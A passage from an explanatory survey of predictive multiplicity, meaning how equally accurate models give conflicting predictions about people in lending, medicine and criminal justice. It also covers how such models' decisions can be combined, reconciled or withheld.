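That rival has a training error of 33.6 percent, against 32.7 percent for the reference model. It changes about 720 of the 4,304 training predictions but makes only about 40 more mistakes, because it corrects the reference model on 8 percent of the records and makes new mistakes on 9 percent. It also changes 15.1 percent of predictions on the test data, so the two models also disagree about people they were not fitted to. The theoretical limit on discrepancy is twice the reference error plus the tolerance, or 66 percent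 here. The actual discrepancy is much lower because both models are wrong about the same 25 percent of records.

Across the eight datasets, ambiguity at this tolerance ranged from 4 to 53 percent. The model class and search method were the same for all eight, and the reference models had similar error rates, between 31 and 38 percent. A developer therefore can't infer from the error rate alone how many decisions are contested.

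Marx and colleagues also tried to narrow the choice of models on the COMPAS data with a fairness criterion, the gap in accuracy between African Americans and other groups. This left 102 competing models within one percent of the best on that criterion too.

### Risk scores in medicine, lending and criminal justice

Watson-Daniels and colleagues studied scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, using logistic regression on seven datasets. For each person and each of eleven target scores between 1 and 99 percent, they fitted the best model that moved the person's score from the reference model's to the target or beyond. They kept the model if its logistic loss was no more than 0.01 above the reference model's. Everyone in all seven datasets had a prediction range wider than a single point.

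A change in a person's score counted as a conflict if a good model moved the score by at least 20 percentage points. The results for three of the tasks follow.

| Task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| New arrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For almost every apnea patient, some good model would change her score by 20 points, but no single good model changes the scores of more than 1.2 percent of patients by that much. A clinic that switched to another good model would probably see few large changes, even though nearly every patient's score depends on which model the clinic uses.

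The ranking of the tasks also depends on how the researchers define a good model. Scores varied most in the apnea data when they required a near-optimal loss, but most in the breast cancer data when they required a near-optimal AUC (the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one).

### Who is most exposed

Watson-Daniels and colleagues generated artificial data and changed one property at a time to find out which people receive conflicting scores. Ambiguity rose from 1 to 21 percent as the two outcomes overlapped more. The earlier result about outliers near the boundary came from a second test. In a third, the data contained a majority and a minority whose features followed different patterns. Ambiguity was much higher in the minority when the majority was ten times as large.

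Simple arithmetic helps explain the last result. Suppose the majority has 1,000 people and the minority has 100. At a tolerance of one percentage point, a rival model may make 11 additional mistakes. If all 11 fall on the minority, they affect 11 percent of that group, compared with only 1.1 percent of the majority if they all fall there.

In the real datasets, fewer than 10 percent of people who shared their features with more than 20 others had ambiguous scores. A model cannot change one such person's score without changing the score of everyone with the same features, which usually reduces accuracy more than changing a single score would. In two datasets where positive outcomes were rare, conflicts often involved positive cases.

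People whose reference score was near 50 percent were also very likely to have a conflict. In one analysis of the breast cancer data, every patient with a score between 45 and 55 percent had one. This is partly due to how logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability. Adding one to the sum raises a score of 50 percent to 73 percent, which counts as a conflict, but raises a score of 5 percent to only about 12 percent, which does not.

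Both teams found large differences between ethnic groups, but the order differed. In Marx and colleagues' data on violent rearrest, 72.9 percent of African Americans and 37.2 percent of white people had contested predictions. In Watson-Daniels and colleagues' analysis of rearrest, 39 percent of African Americans, 49 percent of white people and 98 percent of Hispanic people had conflicting scores. If few of the records concern Hispanic people, the last figure fits the experiment with minorities. Because the order of the other two groups reversed, a developer can't assume that the group most exposed in one task will be the most exposed in another. The two analyses differ in the outcome they predict, the loss, and what they count as a conflict, any of which could explain the reversal.

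### Random choices during training

Training a neural network involves chance, so even a developer who doesn't plan to explore alternatives makes some arbitrary choices. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, from September 2026, separates three sources of chance: the network's random starting weights, the order in which it processes the training data, and dropout. For each source, the researchers trained 100 networks that differed only in that source, then another 100 in which all three varied.

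They repeated this on five datasets, with four settings for the number of examples processed at a time. Three datasets are tables of measurements of spoken letters, handwritten digits and artificial waveforms. The other two contain small images, one of clothing and the other of everyday objects and animals. They kept the networks whose test accuracy was within a tolerance of the best in the group, and tried ten tolerances between 0.1 and 3 percentage points.

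In the tabular data, changing the starting weights usually produced the fewest good networks but the most disagreement. Changing the data order or the dropout produced more good networks, but they mostly agreed. Set size can't explain this difference, because adding a model to a set never lowers ambiguity. When all three varied, the results were close to those for starting weights alone. An audit that retrains a network many times from the same starting weights could therefore miss much of the disagreement.

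Ambiguity reached about 50 percent for the object and animal images and usually stayed below 20 percent for clothing. For the objects and animals, it levelled off at moderate tolerances, so most of the conflict already appeared among the first good networks. Ambiguity also settled early in Frohnapfel and colleagues' employment survey as they added models to a varied set.

None of these datasets involves a decision about a person, and the image tasks have ten possible answers instead of two, which gives the networks more ways to disagree. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to lending decisions. The ranking of the three sources is more useful, although it was much weaker for the images. The researchers used a different kind of network for images than for tables, so they could not tell whether the data or the network weakened it.

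### Language models fine-tuned for decisions about people

A language model can be useful to an institution with few labelled records because the model has already learned from a large amount of text. The developer turns each table row into sentences, such as "The income is 30,000", and fine-tunes the model by training it further on the labelled rows. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) measured how much models fine-tuned this way disagree.

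Researchers fine-tuned the language model T0 40 times with different random seeds and set the tolerance at two percentage points of test error. They counted the people on whom at least two good models disagreed. This count is the same as ambiguity if the reference model is in the set, since two models that disagree cannot both agree with the reference.

| Dataset | Ambiguity, 64 training examples | 128 examples | 512 examples | Average accuracy, 64 to 512 examples |
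|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 10% | 10% | 11% | 83% to 85% |
| German credit | 18% | 17% | 23% | 71% to 72% |
| Diabetes | 29% | 13% | 16% | 71% to 78% |
| Bank marketing | 11% | 15% | 14% | 66% to 81% |
| Heart disease | 6% | 9% | 18% | 78% to 82% |
| Car evaluation | 19% | 16% | 8% | 81% to 94% |

More training examples raised the average accuracy on every dataset, but ambiguity fell clearly only for cars and diabetes, and it tripled for heart disease. For diabetes at 128 examples, the reported discrepancy is 17 percent, which is higher than the reported ambiguity. Discrepancy can't exceed ambiguity, so one of these figures must be wrong. The experiment varies only the seed, so a wider search of fine-tuned models could find more conflict.

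Training dozens of language models is expensive, so Hamman and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs only one. They slightly change the numbers that represent a person inside the model, repeat this 30 times, and compute

local stability = average score of the altered copies − average distance of those scores from the original score

Suppose the model gives its chosen answer a score of 0.90, and three altered copies score 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60. Their average is 0.80 and their average distance from 0.90 is 0.13. Local stability is the first number minus the second, or 0.67. With 128 training examples, this measure tracked the actual disagreement between pairs of models better than the score alone did in most datasets. In the income data, the rank correlation was 0.96 for stability and 0.62 for the score. But in the German credit data, the score did slightly better, with a correlation of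 0.57 compared with 0.54 for stability.

A model can give a confident prediction that training with another random seed would reverse. On a dataset of about 100,000 hospital cases, 20 percent of predictions had a score of at least 0.75 but a stability below 0.75. Hamman and colleagues trained only one model on this dataset, so they did not check how many of these predictions other models would change. The mathematical guarantee behind the measure also assumes that fine-tuned models give the right score on average and behave smoothly around each person.

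T0 and FLAN-T5, the two models tested, date from 2021 and 2022. Current language models are far more capable and may disagree more or less than the table shows.

### Changing the data before training

Defaults are usually much rarer than repayments, so a model can be right most of the time by predicting that everyone will repay. Developers often try to prevent this by balancing the training data. They can copy records of defaulters, remove records of people who repaid, or create artificial defaulters. SMOTE, a common method for creating artificial defaulters, picks a point between two similar real ones. If their incomes are 20,000 and 30,000, the artificial defaulter might have an income of 24,000.

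Cavus and Biecek (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity*, tested ten balancing methods on 21 datasets. They left the test data unchanged and used an automated tool to train a small group of tree-based models for each dataset, with a tolerance of 0.05. All ten methods increased disagreement. Compared with the original data, the method with the largest effect raised average discrepancy from about 0.4 to 0.6, and raised the average share of good models that contradicted the reference model on a given case from 0.1 to 0.2.

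One likely reason is that models trained on very unbalanced data agree because they predict the common outcome for nearly everyone. Balancing makes them predict the rare outcome more often, but not always for the same people. A lender that skipped balancing to reduce disagreement might therefore end up with models that all miss most defaulters. Balancing can also improve performance. SMOTE typically raised AUC by about 0.1, while Near Miss, a method that keeps only the common cases closest to the rare ones, raised it by only 0.02 and left discrepancy at 0.7.

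Marx and colleagues, by contrast, reported that copying records had a negligible effect on their measures. They searched all linear classifiers exactly, while Cavus and Biecek compared a few trained models. In Cavus and Biecek's study, balancing may therefore have affected which models the tool found more than it affected which good models exist.

Cavus and Biecek also tested filtering, which removes features without a statistically significant relation to the outcome. They conclude that filtering reduces multiplicity, and with one balancing method discrepancy fell from 0.5 to 0.3. But their overall tests do not support a general effect. Differences as large as those they observed would arise by chance 88 percent of the time for discrepancy and 78 percent of the time for the average share of contradicting models. When they grouped the results by balancing method, they did find a significant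 difference in that share, but they interpret it as an increase.

The difficulty of the task predicted disagreement better. The good models tended to disagree more when a linear classifier was worse at separating the two outcomes, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.77 for the average share of contradicting models. This matches the experiment in which Watson-Daniels and colleagues made artificial outcomes overlap. However, few of the 21 datasets concern people, and many describe things like wine, spam or software defects.

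### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The search method can change the result fourfold, even with the same data and tolerance. Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, searched for linear classifiers within one percentage point of the best accuracy on the COMPAS data. Their first method trained models to disagree with the best one as much as possible overall, and found contested decisions for 12 percent of people. Their second method trained a separate model for each person in the training data, requiring it to reverse that person's decision, and found contested decisions for 50 percent. On New York police records of street stops, the two methods gave 12 and 53 percent.

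The first method resembles a search for discrepancy because it finds a few models that each change many decisions. It misses people whose decisions only a more specialised model would reverse.

| Source | Data | Models searched | Tolerance | Conflict | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | COMPAS | All linear classifiers | 1 point of error | Opposite prediction | 44% |
| Ali and colleagues, first method | COMPAS | Linear classifiers, few per search | 1 point of accuracy | Opposite prediction | 12% |
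| Ali and colleagues, second method | COMPAS | Linear classifiers, one per person | 1 point of accuracy | Opposite prediction | 50% |
| Watson-Daniels and colleagues | COMPAS | Logistic regressions, up to 11 per person | 0.01 of logistic loss | Score moves by 20 points | 51% |
| Hamman and colleagues | German credit | 40 fine-tuned language models | 2 points of error | Opposite prediction | 17–23% |

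The experiments behind the COMPAS rows also differ in setup. Marx and colleagues used 18 features and counted conflicts in the training data, while Ali and colleagues used seven features and counted conflicts in held-out data. These differences may explain why an approximate search found slightly more conflict than an exact one.

Converting an ambiguity figure from one tolerance to another requires knowing people's reversal tolerances. If everyone's reversal tolerance were 0.5 points, ambiguity would be 100 percent at tolerances of both one and two points. If everyone's were 1.5 points, ambiguity would still be 100 percent at two points but zero at one.

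The same tolerance also allows a larger relative increase in mistakes on easy tasks than on hard ones. In the COMPAS data, one more percentage point of error means about 3 percent more mistakes than the reference model makes. The language models trained on 512 car records had an average error of 6 percent, so two more points would mean a third more mistakes. A bank might accept a model with the first increase as equally good but reject one with the second.

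### The same decision for different reasons

Good models that agree on a decision may still rely on different features (decision-basis multiplicity). In linear models, a developer can see these differences in the weights. In the COMPAS example, the rival model that changes 17 percent of predictions subtracts 7.5 points if the charge is a misdemeanour, while the reference model subtracts 0.2.

A neural network has no such list of weights, so researchers use attribution methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* uses four. The first measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each feature. The second adds up these responses along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The third hides parts of the input and records how the score changes. The fourth divides the score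 among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, back to the features.

The researchers took pairs of good networks that gave the same answer for the same case. They listed the features with the highest attributions for each network and calculated the share that appeared on both lists. With 20 features, a list of the top 25 percent has five features, and if three of them match, the overlap is 0.6. Two random lists of this length would overlap by 0.25 on average, so an overlap is only meaningful relative to the length of the lists. The researchers repeated the comparison with the top 5, 10 and 20 percent.

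In the tabular data, explanations generally overlapped least between networks with different starting weights, even though these networks gave the same answers in the cases compared. Explanations overlapped more when the networks differed only in data order or dropout. For images, the differences were smaller, and raising the tolerance to admit slightly less accurate networks hardly changed the overlap.

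A low overlap is evidence that two networks use different features, but not proof that they work differently inside. Suppose two networks both approve applicants with incomes above 30,000. One network's score jumps at that point and then stays flat, while the other's keeps rising slowly. For an applicant who earns 50,000, a tiny increase in income raises the second score but not the first. The first attribution method would therefore rank income low for one network and high for the other, although both apply nearly the same rule. Lists can also differ because two features with almost equal attributions swap places at the cut-off.

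The attribution methods can disagree about the same network and case, so part of the difference may come from the method. High overlap does not prove that the networks share a mechanism, because a list of important features does not show how a network combines them. To test the mechanism, researchers would have to intervene inside the networks and see whether the same changes had the same effects.

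### From benchmark records to real decisions

Many of these datasets are old. One of the sources used by Marx and colleagues follows prisoners released in 1994, and the German credit and income datasets have been public since the 1990s. Such data can show that good models conflict, but a current lender has different applicants, features and default rates. Language models may also have been trained on datasets that have been online for decades, which could make their predictions agree more than they would on a bank's private records.

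The outcomes used as labels are often imperfect substitutes for what the institution wants to know, such as arrests used in place of new offences. Different labels could change both the Rashomon set and the list of contested decisions.

No judge or loan officer took part in these experiments. The linear models fitted to the COMPAS data are not the commercial tool, and a judge who sees a risk score also has other information and can overrule the score. The 44 percent is the share of predictions that were contested in a dataset the researchers had balanced. The share of defendants whose treatment would have changed could be much smaller. Conflict can also be lower in an institution's own records. Singh and Castillo found that all the models they considered made the same prediction for nearly 70 percent of cases in their Catalan prison data, largely because the models made the same mistakes.

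## Combining the models' predictions into one decision

An institution that finds several equally good models still has to give each person one answer. The table shows three loan applicants' scores under five good models and the results of four common rules for combining those scores. The bank lends at 0.70 and above.

| Applicant | Scores, models 1 to 5 | Average score | Majority vote | Chance of a loan from a random model | Most favourable score |
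|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.72, 0.71, 0.73, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.60, refuse | 3 to 2, lend | 60% | 0.73, lend |
| Omar | 0.95, 0.92, 0.68, 0.66, 0.69 | 0.78, lend | 2 to 3, refuse | 40% | 0.95, lend |
| Lena | 0.60, 0.55, 0.64, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.62, refuse | 1 to 4, refuse | 20% | 0.71, lend |

Averaging and voting give opposite answers for Mia and Omar. A vote counts only which side of the threshold each score falls on, so Mia's three narrow approvals win. An average also reflects how far each score is from the threshold, and her two low scores pull it well below 0.70.

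Averaging has a guarantee in terms of squared error, the loss used in least-squares regression. For any applicant,

average squared error of the models = squared error of the average score + variance of the scores

The variance of Mia's scores is 0.021, so the squared error of her average score is 0.021 lower than the models' average squared error, whether or not she repays. If all the models gave her the same score, averaging would not reduce the error. The guarantee applies only to scores, and the average can still fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

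A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual models, or somewhat less accurate. In the earlier example of four linear models, each model is wrong about 25 of the 100 people, but a majority vote is right about all 100 because no two models share a mistake. Shared mistakes can make the vote worse than the individual models. If three models are each wrong about 20 percent of people, and every mistake is shared by exactly two of the models, the vote is wrong about 30 percent of people.

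The vote of the four linear models is not a linear model, and a combination of small trees is usually not a small tree. Singh and Castillo therefore object that combining models makes high-stakes decisions harder to interpret. They also note that the people affected often dislike random choice.

A bank that chooses at random can draw one model for everybody or a new one for each applicant. Mia's chance of a loan is 60 percent either way. But no single model approves both Mia and Lena, so they can both get loans only with separate draws, and the chance of that is 12 percent. Separate draws can also give two applicants with identical features different decisions on the same day.

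If the bank judges each applicant by the model most favourable to them, all three get a loan. Finding more good models can only add approvals, and in a very flexible model class this rule would approve everyone. The bank bears the cost when applicants like Lena, whom four out of five models would refuse, default more often. Singh and Castillo propose the equivalent rule for prisoners, which assigns each prisoner the lowest risk given by any good model. A bank could also withhold the automatic decision when the models are nearly evenly split.

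### What the weights assume

The average and the vote in the table give every model in the Rashomon set the same weight. A model at the edge of the tolerance therefore counts as much as the best one, while a model just outside the tolerance gets no weight.

Weighting by fit avoids that jump. Suppose the five models' average logistic losses on 1,000 past borrowers exceed the lowest by 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.005. A Bayesian analysis that starts with equal probabilities for the five makes each weight proportional to

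exp(−1,000 × excess loss)

Model 1 then gets 65 percent of the weight, model 2 gets 24 percent and model 3 gets 9 percent. Mia's weighted average is 0.71, so she gets the loan, which she would not have got with the plain average. With 100,000 borrowers and the same excess losses, model 1 would have nearly all the weight, and the bank would in effect be using a single model again.

Another option is to weight each model by how often training produces it, as Cooper and colleagues do when they define self-consistency. If training produces model 4 in six runs out of ten and each of the others in one, Mia's share of the vote falls from 60 to 30 percent. The weighted vote shows what the bank's own procedure would usually have decided. It also gives the bank some control over the result, because changing the training settings would change how often each model is produced.

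An equally weighted average, like a conflict ratio, depends on how the bank counts trees with identical predictions. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, argue for keeping only one tree for each pattern of predictions before averaging, so that the most common pattern does not dominate. A rare pattern then has as much influence as one that thousands of trees share.

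Edelhertz and colleagues tested whether averaging over a Rashomon set makes predictions more stable. They removed one record at a time from the training data, retrained, and checked whether predictions for new cases changed. Their main application was verbal autopsy, which infers a cause of death from an interview with the family. Averaging over good models could make an unstable algorithm more stable, but only if the models disagreed enough. The researchers do not consider the method a general substitute for subbagging, which averages models trained on random subsets of the records. Subbagging can also make an already stable algorithm less stable when the number of subsets is limited.

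The most favourable rule needs no weights. It depends only on which models the bank has found.

### How data can settle a large disagreement

All of these rules combine the models' predictions without changing the models. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that if two models disagree substantially about many people, we can use the data to show that at least one is wrong and to improve it.

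Suppose two models' scores differ by more than ε for a share α of the population. (Here ε is a gap between scores, not the tolerance of a Rashomon set.) These people fall into two groups, those who score higher under model 1 and those who score higher under model 2. At least one group contains α/2 or more of the population. Within that group, the same model gives everyone the higher score, so the models' average scores also differ by more than ε. The group's actual repayment rate can't be within ε/2 of both averages, so at least one model's average is off by ε/2 or more.

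To correct that model, add the gap Δ between the repayment rate and the model's average score to its score for everyone in the group. If the group's share of the population is μ, y is an outcome and f is a score, the model's squared error falls by

μ × average of [(y − f)² − (y − f − Δ)²] = μ × (2Δ² − Δ²) = μΔ²

The first step uses the fact that the average of y − f in the group is Δ. Since μ is at least α/2 and Δ is at least ε/2, each correction lowers the squared error of one model by at least αε²/8.

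Suppose the group is 100 people out of 1,000, and model 1 gives each of them a score of 0.75 while model 2 gives each of them 0.50. If 55 of them repaid, the repayment rate is 0.55, so model 1 is off by 0.20 and model 2 by 0.05. Subtracting 0.20 from model 1's scores for the group lowers its squared error over the whole population by 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. Model 1 now gives them 0.55, so at a threshold of 0.70 both models refuse all 100 people, whom model 1 used to approve.

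Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end. Roth and colleagues round each correction to a fixed grid, which helps them extend the result to new people but halves the guaranteed improvement. If the models start with squared errors B₁ and B₂, the number of corrections is at most

(B₁ + B₂) × 16 / (αε²)

When the process stops, the share of people whose two scores differ by more than ε is less than α. If both models have an error of 0.2, the process makes at most 3,200 corrections when ε is 0.2 and α is 5 percent, and at most 256,000 when ε is 0.05 and α is 1 percent.

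This is consistent with the existence of Rashomon sets. Roth and colleagues explain that conflicting models of equal accuracy arise because developers search within a restricted class, and a corrected model may lie outside that class. A small tree with corrections for particular groups is no longer a small tree, so a bank that chose small trees for their simplicity loses some of it.

### Why a lone case stays open

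The argument requires a group large enough for its repayment rate to be measured precisely. In the example above, 55 repayments out of 100 give a rate of 55 percent with a margin of error of about 10 points, which rules out model 1's 0.75 but not model 2's 0.50. If the models disagreed about only ten people and six repaid, the margin would be 30 points and both scores would remain plausible. A single applicant has only one outcome, and a repayment is compatible with either score.

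The bank must also test the models on data that is new to both of them. Roth and colleagues call the amount of data needed remarkably small because it does not grow with the complexity of the models, but it can still be large. If the bank wants 95 percent confidence that the two models' scores will differ by more than 0.2 for at most 10 percent of new people, it needs over 50 million records by their formula, with α at 5 percent. This worst-case figure allows for thousands of corrections.

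Roth and colleagues consider a man called Kasey, who is among the 1 percent of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They concede that they can say nothing about his true probability. They can guarantee only that few people are in his position, which makes it practical for an institution to refer such cases to a panel of experts or to use the most favourable prediction. That guarantee holds only if the data resemble the population to which the institution applies the models.

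Reconciled models may also agree on a poor answer. Among the four linear models described earlier, model a predicts "positive" and model b "negative" for all 50 people with x₁ = 1, half of whom are positive. If we treat these predictions as scores of 1 and 0, each differs by 0.5 from the group's positive rate, and correcting both models gives everyone in the group a score of 0.5. The models now agree about all 100 people, and each model's mean squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The procedure stops there because no disagreement is left, even though the second feature, x₂, perfectly separates the group's 25 positive people from its 25 negative ones.

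Roth and colleagues also propose the contestable model, under which someone who noticed the pattern could still object. Anyone may name a group whose average outcome the model seems to get wrong. The developer checks each challenge against a set of records attached to the model, and corrects the model only if the group and the error are both large enough. Adding random noise to each check lets the developer reuse the same records for a very large number of challenges. People with profile (1, 0) could use this process to raise their score from 0.5 to 1, but an applicant whose circumstances nobody shares could not.

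Reconciled scores can still fall on opposite sides of the threshold, because with ε at 0.2, scores of 0.61 and 0.79 count as agreeing. A smaller ε makes this rarer but does not rule it out.

### Tests of the reconciliation procedure

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran the first tests of this procedure in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025). They used COMPAS, German credit, the Adult income data, a dataset on crime in US communities, and three tasks from a US census survey. For each run, they found two models whose squared errors differed by at most 0.05 and whose scores differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5 percent of people. In 4,517 runs, the procedure never needed more than seven corrections, although the theoretical limits averaged about 2,800. The share of people whose two scores differed by more than 0.2 nearly always fell to zero, and squared error generally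 fell too.

To combine more than two models, they reconciled two, kept one of the results, reconciled it with a third model, and so on. The final model's squared error was 0.032 lower than that of a majority vote and 0.012 lower than that of either way of drawing a model at random. Squared error probably accounts for part of the advantage over voting, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily and a vote gives only 0 or 1. Averaging the models' predictions did better than reconciling them, with an error 0.130 lower than the final model's.

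The order of the models also affects the result. On the income data, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. A bank that adopts the procedure to avoid choosing a model arbitrarily still has to choose an order.

Behzad and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage over voting. They call a vote a compromise, because the outvoted models still disagree, and reconciliation a consensus, because the data justify every change. They also prove that a reconciled model's squared error exceeds that of the better original by at most 4ε + 3α. At their own settings this comes to 0.95, and the largest possible squared error is 1, so the bound guarantees very little. In their experiments, replacing two or three good models with random ones was enough to spoil the vote, while reconciliation still worked as long as one good model remained. However, a Rashomon set would already exclude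 such bad models.

### Editing a whole set of models

In January 2026, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin adapted the idea to a larger set of models in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. For each dataset, they trained models of five types, including random forests and neural networks, and kept the 25 with the lowest squared error on validation data. They tested three ways to bring the models' scores closer together.

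Outlier correction treats a borrower's label as an error if he repaid despite a very low average score from the models, or defaulted despite a very high one. The developer flips these labels in the training data and retrains the models, and replaces them with the average score in the validation data. The experiments flipped 2 percent of training labels. Some of those labels may have been wrong, but others may have correctly recorded that someone repaid despite a very low score, and flipping them erases evidence that the models were overconfident.

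Local patching corrects each model's score for a new applicant separately. The developer finds the five most similar people in the validation data and checks whether the model scored each one too low or too high. If more than 60 percent of the errors are in the same direction, the developer adds the average of those errors to the applicant's score, provided the same correction does not increase the squared error among the five.

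Suppose a model gives the applicant and all five neighbours a score of 0.5, and four of the neighbours repaid. Those four errors are +0.5 each, so the patch raises her score to 1.0. The average squared error among the neighbours falls from 0.25 to 0.20, so the method keeps the patch. A score of 0.8, the neighbours' repayment rate, would have reduced the error to 0.16. With yes-or-no outcomes, the method therefore tends to push scores too far towards 0 or 1. This may help explain why patching alone lowered accuracy on all four datasets, although the researchers suspect that five neighbours were too few.

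Pairwise reconciliation is closest to the procedure of Roth and colleagues. It repeats these steps:

1. Find the pairs of models whose scores differ most on the validation data.
2. For each pair, collect the people for whom one particular model scores higher by more than a small gap (0.03 or 0.05), using whichever direction gives the larger group. Skip the pair if the group has fewer than 15 people.
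3. Pick the model with the higher squared error in that group.
4. Shift its scores halfway between two corrections, one that would match the group's average outcome and one that would match the original average score of all 25 models.
5. Keep the shift only if it lowers the model's squared error in the group, and then apply it to new people about whom the same two models disagree in the same direction.

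In the earlier example, model 1 predicted a repayment rate of 0.75 for the group, and 55 percent repaid. If the average prediction of all 25 models is 0.65, the correction toward the actual rate is −0.20, the correction toward the average prediction is −0.10, and the shift is their mean, −0.15. Each shift therefore gives the other models' predictions as much weight as the outcomes. The minimum group size of 15 people is also small. A repayment rate from so few people can have a margin of error of 25 percentage points, far more than a 5-point gap between models.

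The table shows the results as percentage changes from simply averaging the 25 models. Disagreement is the share of people for whom two models' scores differ by more than five points, averaged over all pairs.

| Dataset | Disagreement, reconciliation only | Accuracy, reconciliation only | Disagreement, all three methods | Accuracy, all three methods | Accuracy, best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
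| Income (Adult) | −99.7% | +0.3% | −98.8% | +0.3% | +0.4% |
| COMPAS | −99.8% | −0.7% | −99.0% | −0.7% | +0.4% |
| Moved home | −90.5% | +1.0% | −87.7% | +0.9% | −0.1% |
| Travel to work | −96.1% | +2.6% | −95.6% | +2.4% | +2.6% |

If two models originally differed by more than five points on 60 percent of people in the income data, they would differ by that much on about 0.2 percent after reconciliation. Accuracy changed little; a change of +0.3 percent would raise it from 85 percent to just under 85.3 percent. Local patching alone reduced disagreement by only 19 to 40 percent.

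Haghighat and colleagues say patching has a different benefit, which is that it reduces the average gap between each person's score and the outcomes of 30 similar people. This measure favours extreme scores. If 80 percent of the similar people repaid, a score of 0.8 has an average gap of 0.32, while a score of 1.0 has an average gap of 0.20. Majority voting, which also tends to produce extreme scores, had a smaller average gap than patching on every dataset.

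### Whether the edits remove uncertainty

The case for editing is that each accepted shift makes a model more accurate on data it was not trained on. On this view, the models converge because editing removes their errors, whereas a vote or an average leaves the models' disagreement unchanged. Haghighat and colleagues conclude that the reconciled scores are less biased locally and harder to challenge than any single model's. They add that a developer can train one interpretable model to reproduce these scores, so the bank does not have to deploy 25 edited models.

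However, a fall in disagreement is weak evidence for this, because replacing every model's scores with the average of all 25 would eliminate disagreement without correcting anything. Accuracy is a better test. Reconciliation was clearly more accurate than averaging on the two census tasks, slightly more accurate on the income data, and no more accurate on COMPAS. But the single model with the best validation accuracy did at least as well as reconciliation on three of the four datasets.

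An applicant can also point to the original models. Her objection would no longer hold if the edited model were so much better that the originals fell outside the tolerance. But with gains this small and a tolerance of one percentage point, many of the originals would probably stay within it. The edits give the bank a consistent answer, and sometimes a more accurate one, but they do not make a contested decision robust. A bank that uses them should therefore keep the original prediction range on file and report it with the decision.

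### Advice that works for one model and fails another

People who are refused a loan often want to know what they could change to get one. For a single model, a developer can search for the smallest change in the applicant's features that reverses the decision, such as owing 2,000 less. Researchers call this change a counterfactual explanation and the opportunity to act on it recourse.

Combining models by majority vote makes it harder to tell a refused applicant what to change. Suppose three models all refuse her. Model 1 would approve her if she paid off 2,000 of debt, model 2 if she earned 3,000 more, and model 3 if she had spent another year in her job. If she only pays off the debt, the other two models still refuse her, and so does the bank. She needs approval from two models, but moving to a better-paid job to satisfy model 2 would restart the time in her job that model 3 considers.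 The bank can avoid giving useless advice by checking whether each suggested change would reverse the majority vote. Even then, a change that only just satisfies two models may no longer be enough after the bank retrains them. A change that satisfies every good model is safer but usually requires more of her.

Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, tested two simple ways to add advice to a majority vote. The first gives the person the suggestions from all the models in the majority. In their experiments, at least one of these suggestions nearly always failed for another model in that majority. The second keeps only suggestions that work for every model in the majority, which left up to 70 percent of people with no suggestions.

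Their own method chooses the decision and the advice together. It borrows from computational argumentation, a set of formal methods for handling conflicting claims, and treats each model and each model's suggestion as an argument. Two models conflict if they make different predictions for the applicant, and a model conflicts with a suggestion that would not change its prediction. A model and its own suggestion support each other. The user can also rank the models, for example by accuracy, so that a lower-ranked model can't defeat a higher-ranked one. The method looks for groups of models and suggestions that contain no conflict and can counter every challenge from outside the group. It takes the decision and the advice from the largest such group.

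This can overturn a majority. In one example by Jiang and colleagues, models 1, 2 and 3 refuse an applicant a loan, and models 4 and 5 approve him. Models 2 and 5 rank highest. Model 2's suggestion does not work for model 1, and neither model 1's nor model 3's works for model 2, so model 2 is in a group by itself. Models 4 and 5 are compatible and form the larger group, so the applicant gets the loan.

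Conflicting suggestions from the models that refuse an applicant don't seem a good reason to give him the loan. They show that these models draw their boundaries in different places, which is some reason to trust their agreement less, but they are little evidence of whether he will repay. The same mechanism could also refuse an applicant whom most models approve.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on two credit datasets and COMPAS, with groups of 10 to 30 small neural networks. The strictest version always returned at least one suggestion, and every suggestion worked for all the models in the chosen group. Without a ranking of the models, its accuracy was close to a majority vote's on two of the three datasets. On the third, a credit dataset, it was 68 to 69 percent, compared with 70 to 71 percent for the vote. Ranking the models by accuracy raised the results to the vote's level or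 above. But the researchers ranked the models on the same test cases they used to measure the results, so a bank should expect a smaller gain.

The guarantee also covers only the models in the chosen group. If the bank later deploys a model outside that group, an applicant who followed the suggestion could be refused again.

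## Withholding a decision when the models disagree

Voting or averaging gives an answer for every applicant, even one on whom ten good models split 5 to 5. A bank can instead decide automatically only when enough of the models agree, and pass the other cases to a loan officer. This abstention makes automatic decisions depend less on which model the bank happened to train. Its effect on their accuracy depends on how often the models agree on a wrong answer.

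### A statistical test for the vote

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, treat the few models that vote on a decision as a sample of all the models that one training procedure could produce. An applicant's "mode prediction", in their terms, is the answer that most of those possible models would give her.

The bank trains several models and counts their votes. It then works out how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both answers were equally common among all possible models. If this probability is at most 5 percent, the bank gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it abstains. With ten models, the probability of a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0, in either direction, is

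2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 2.1 percent

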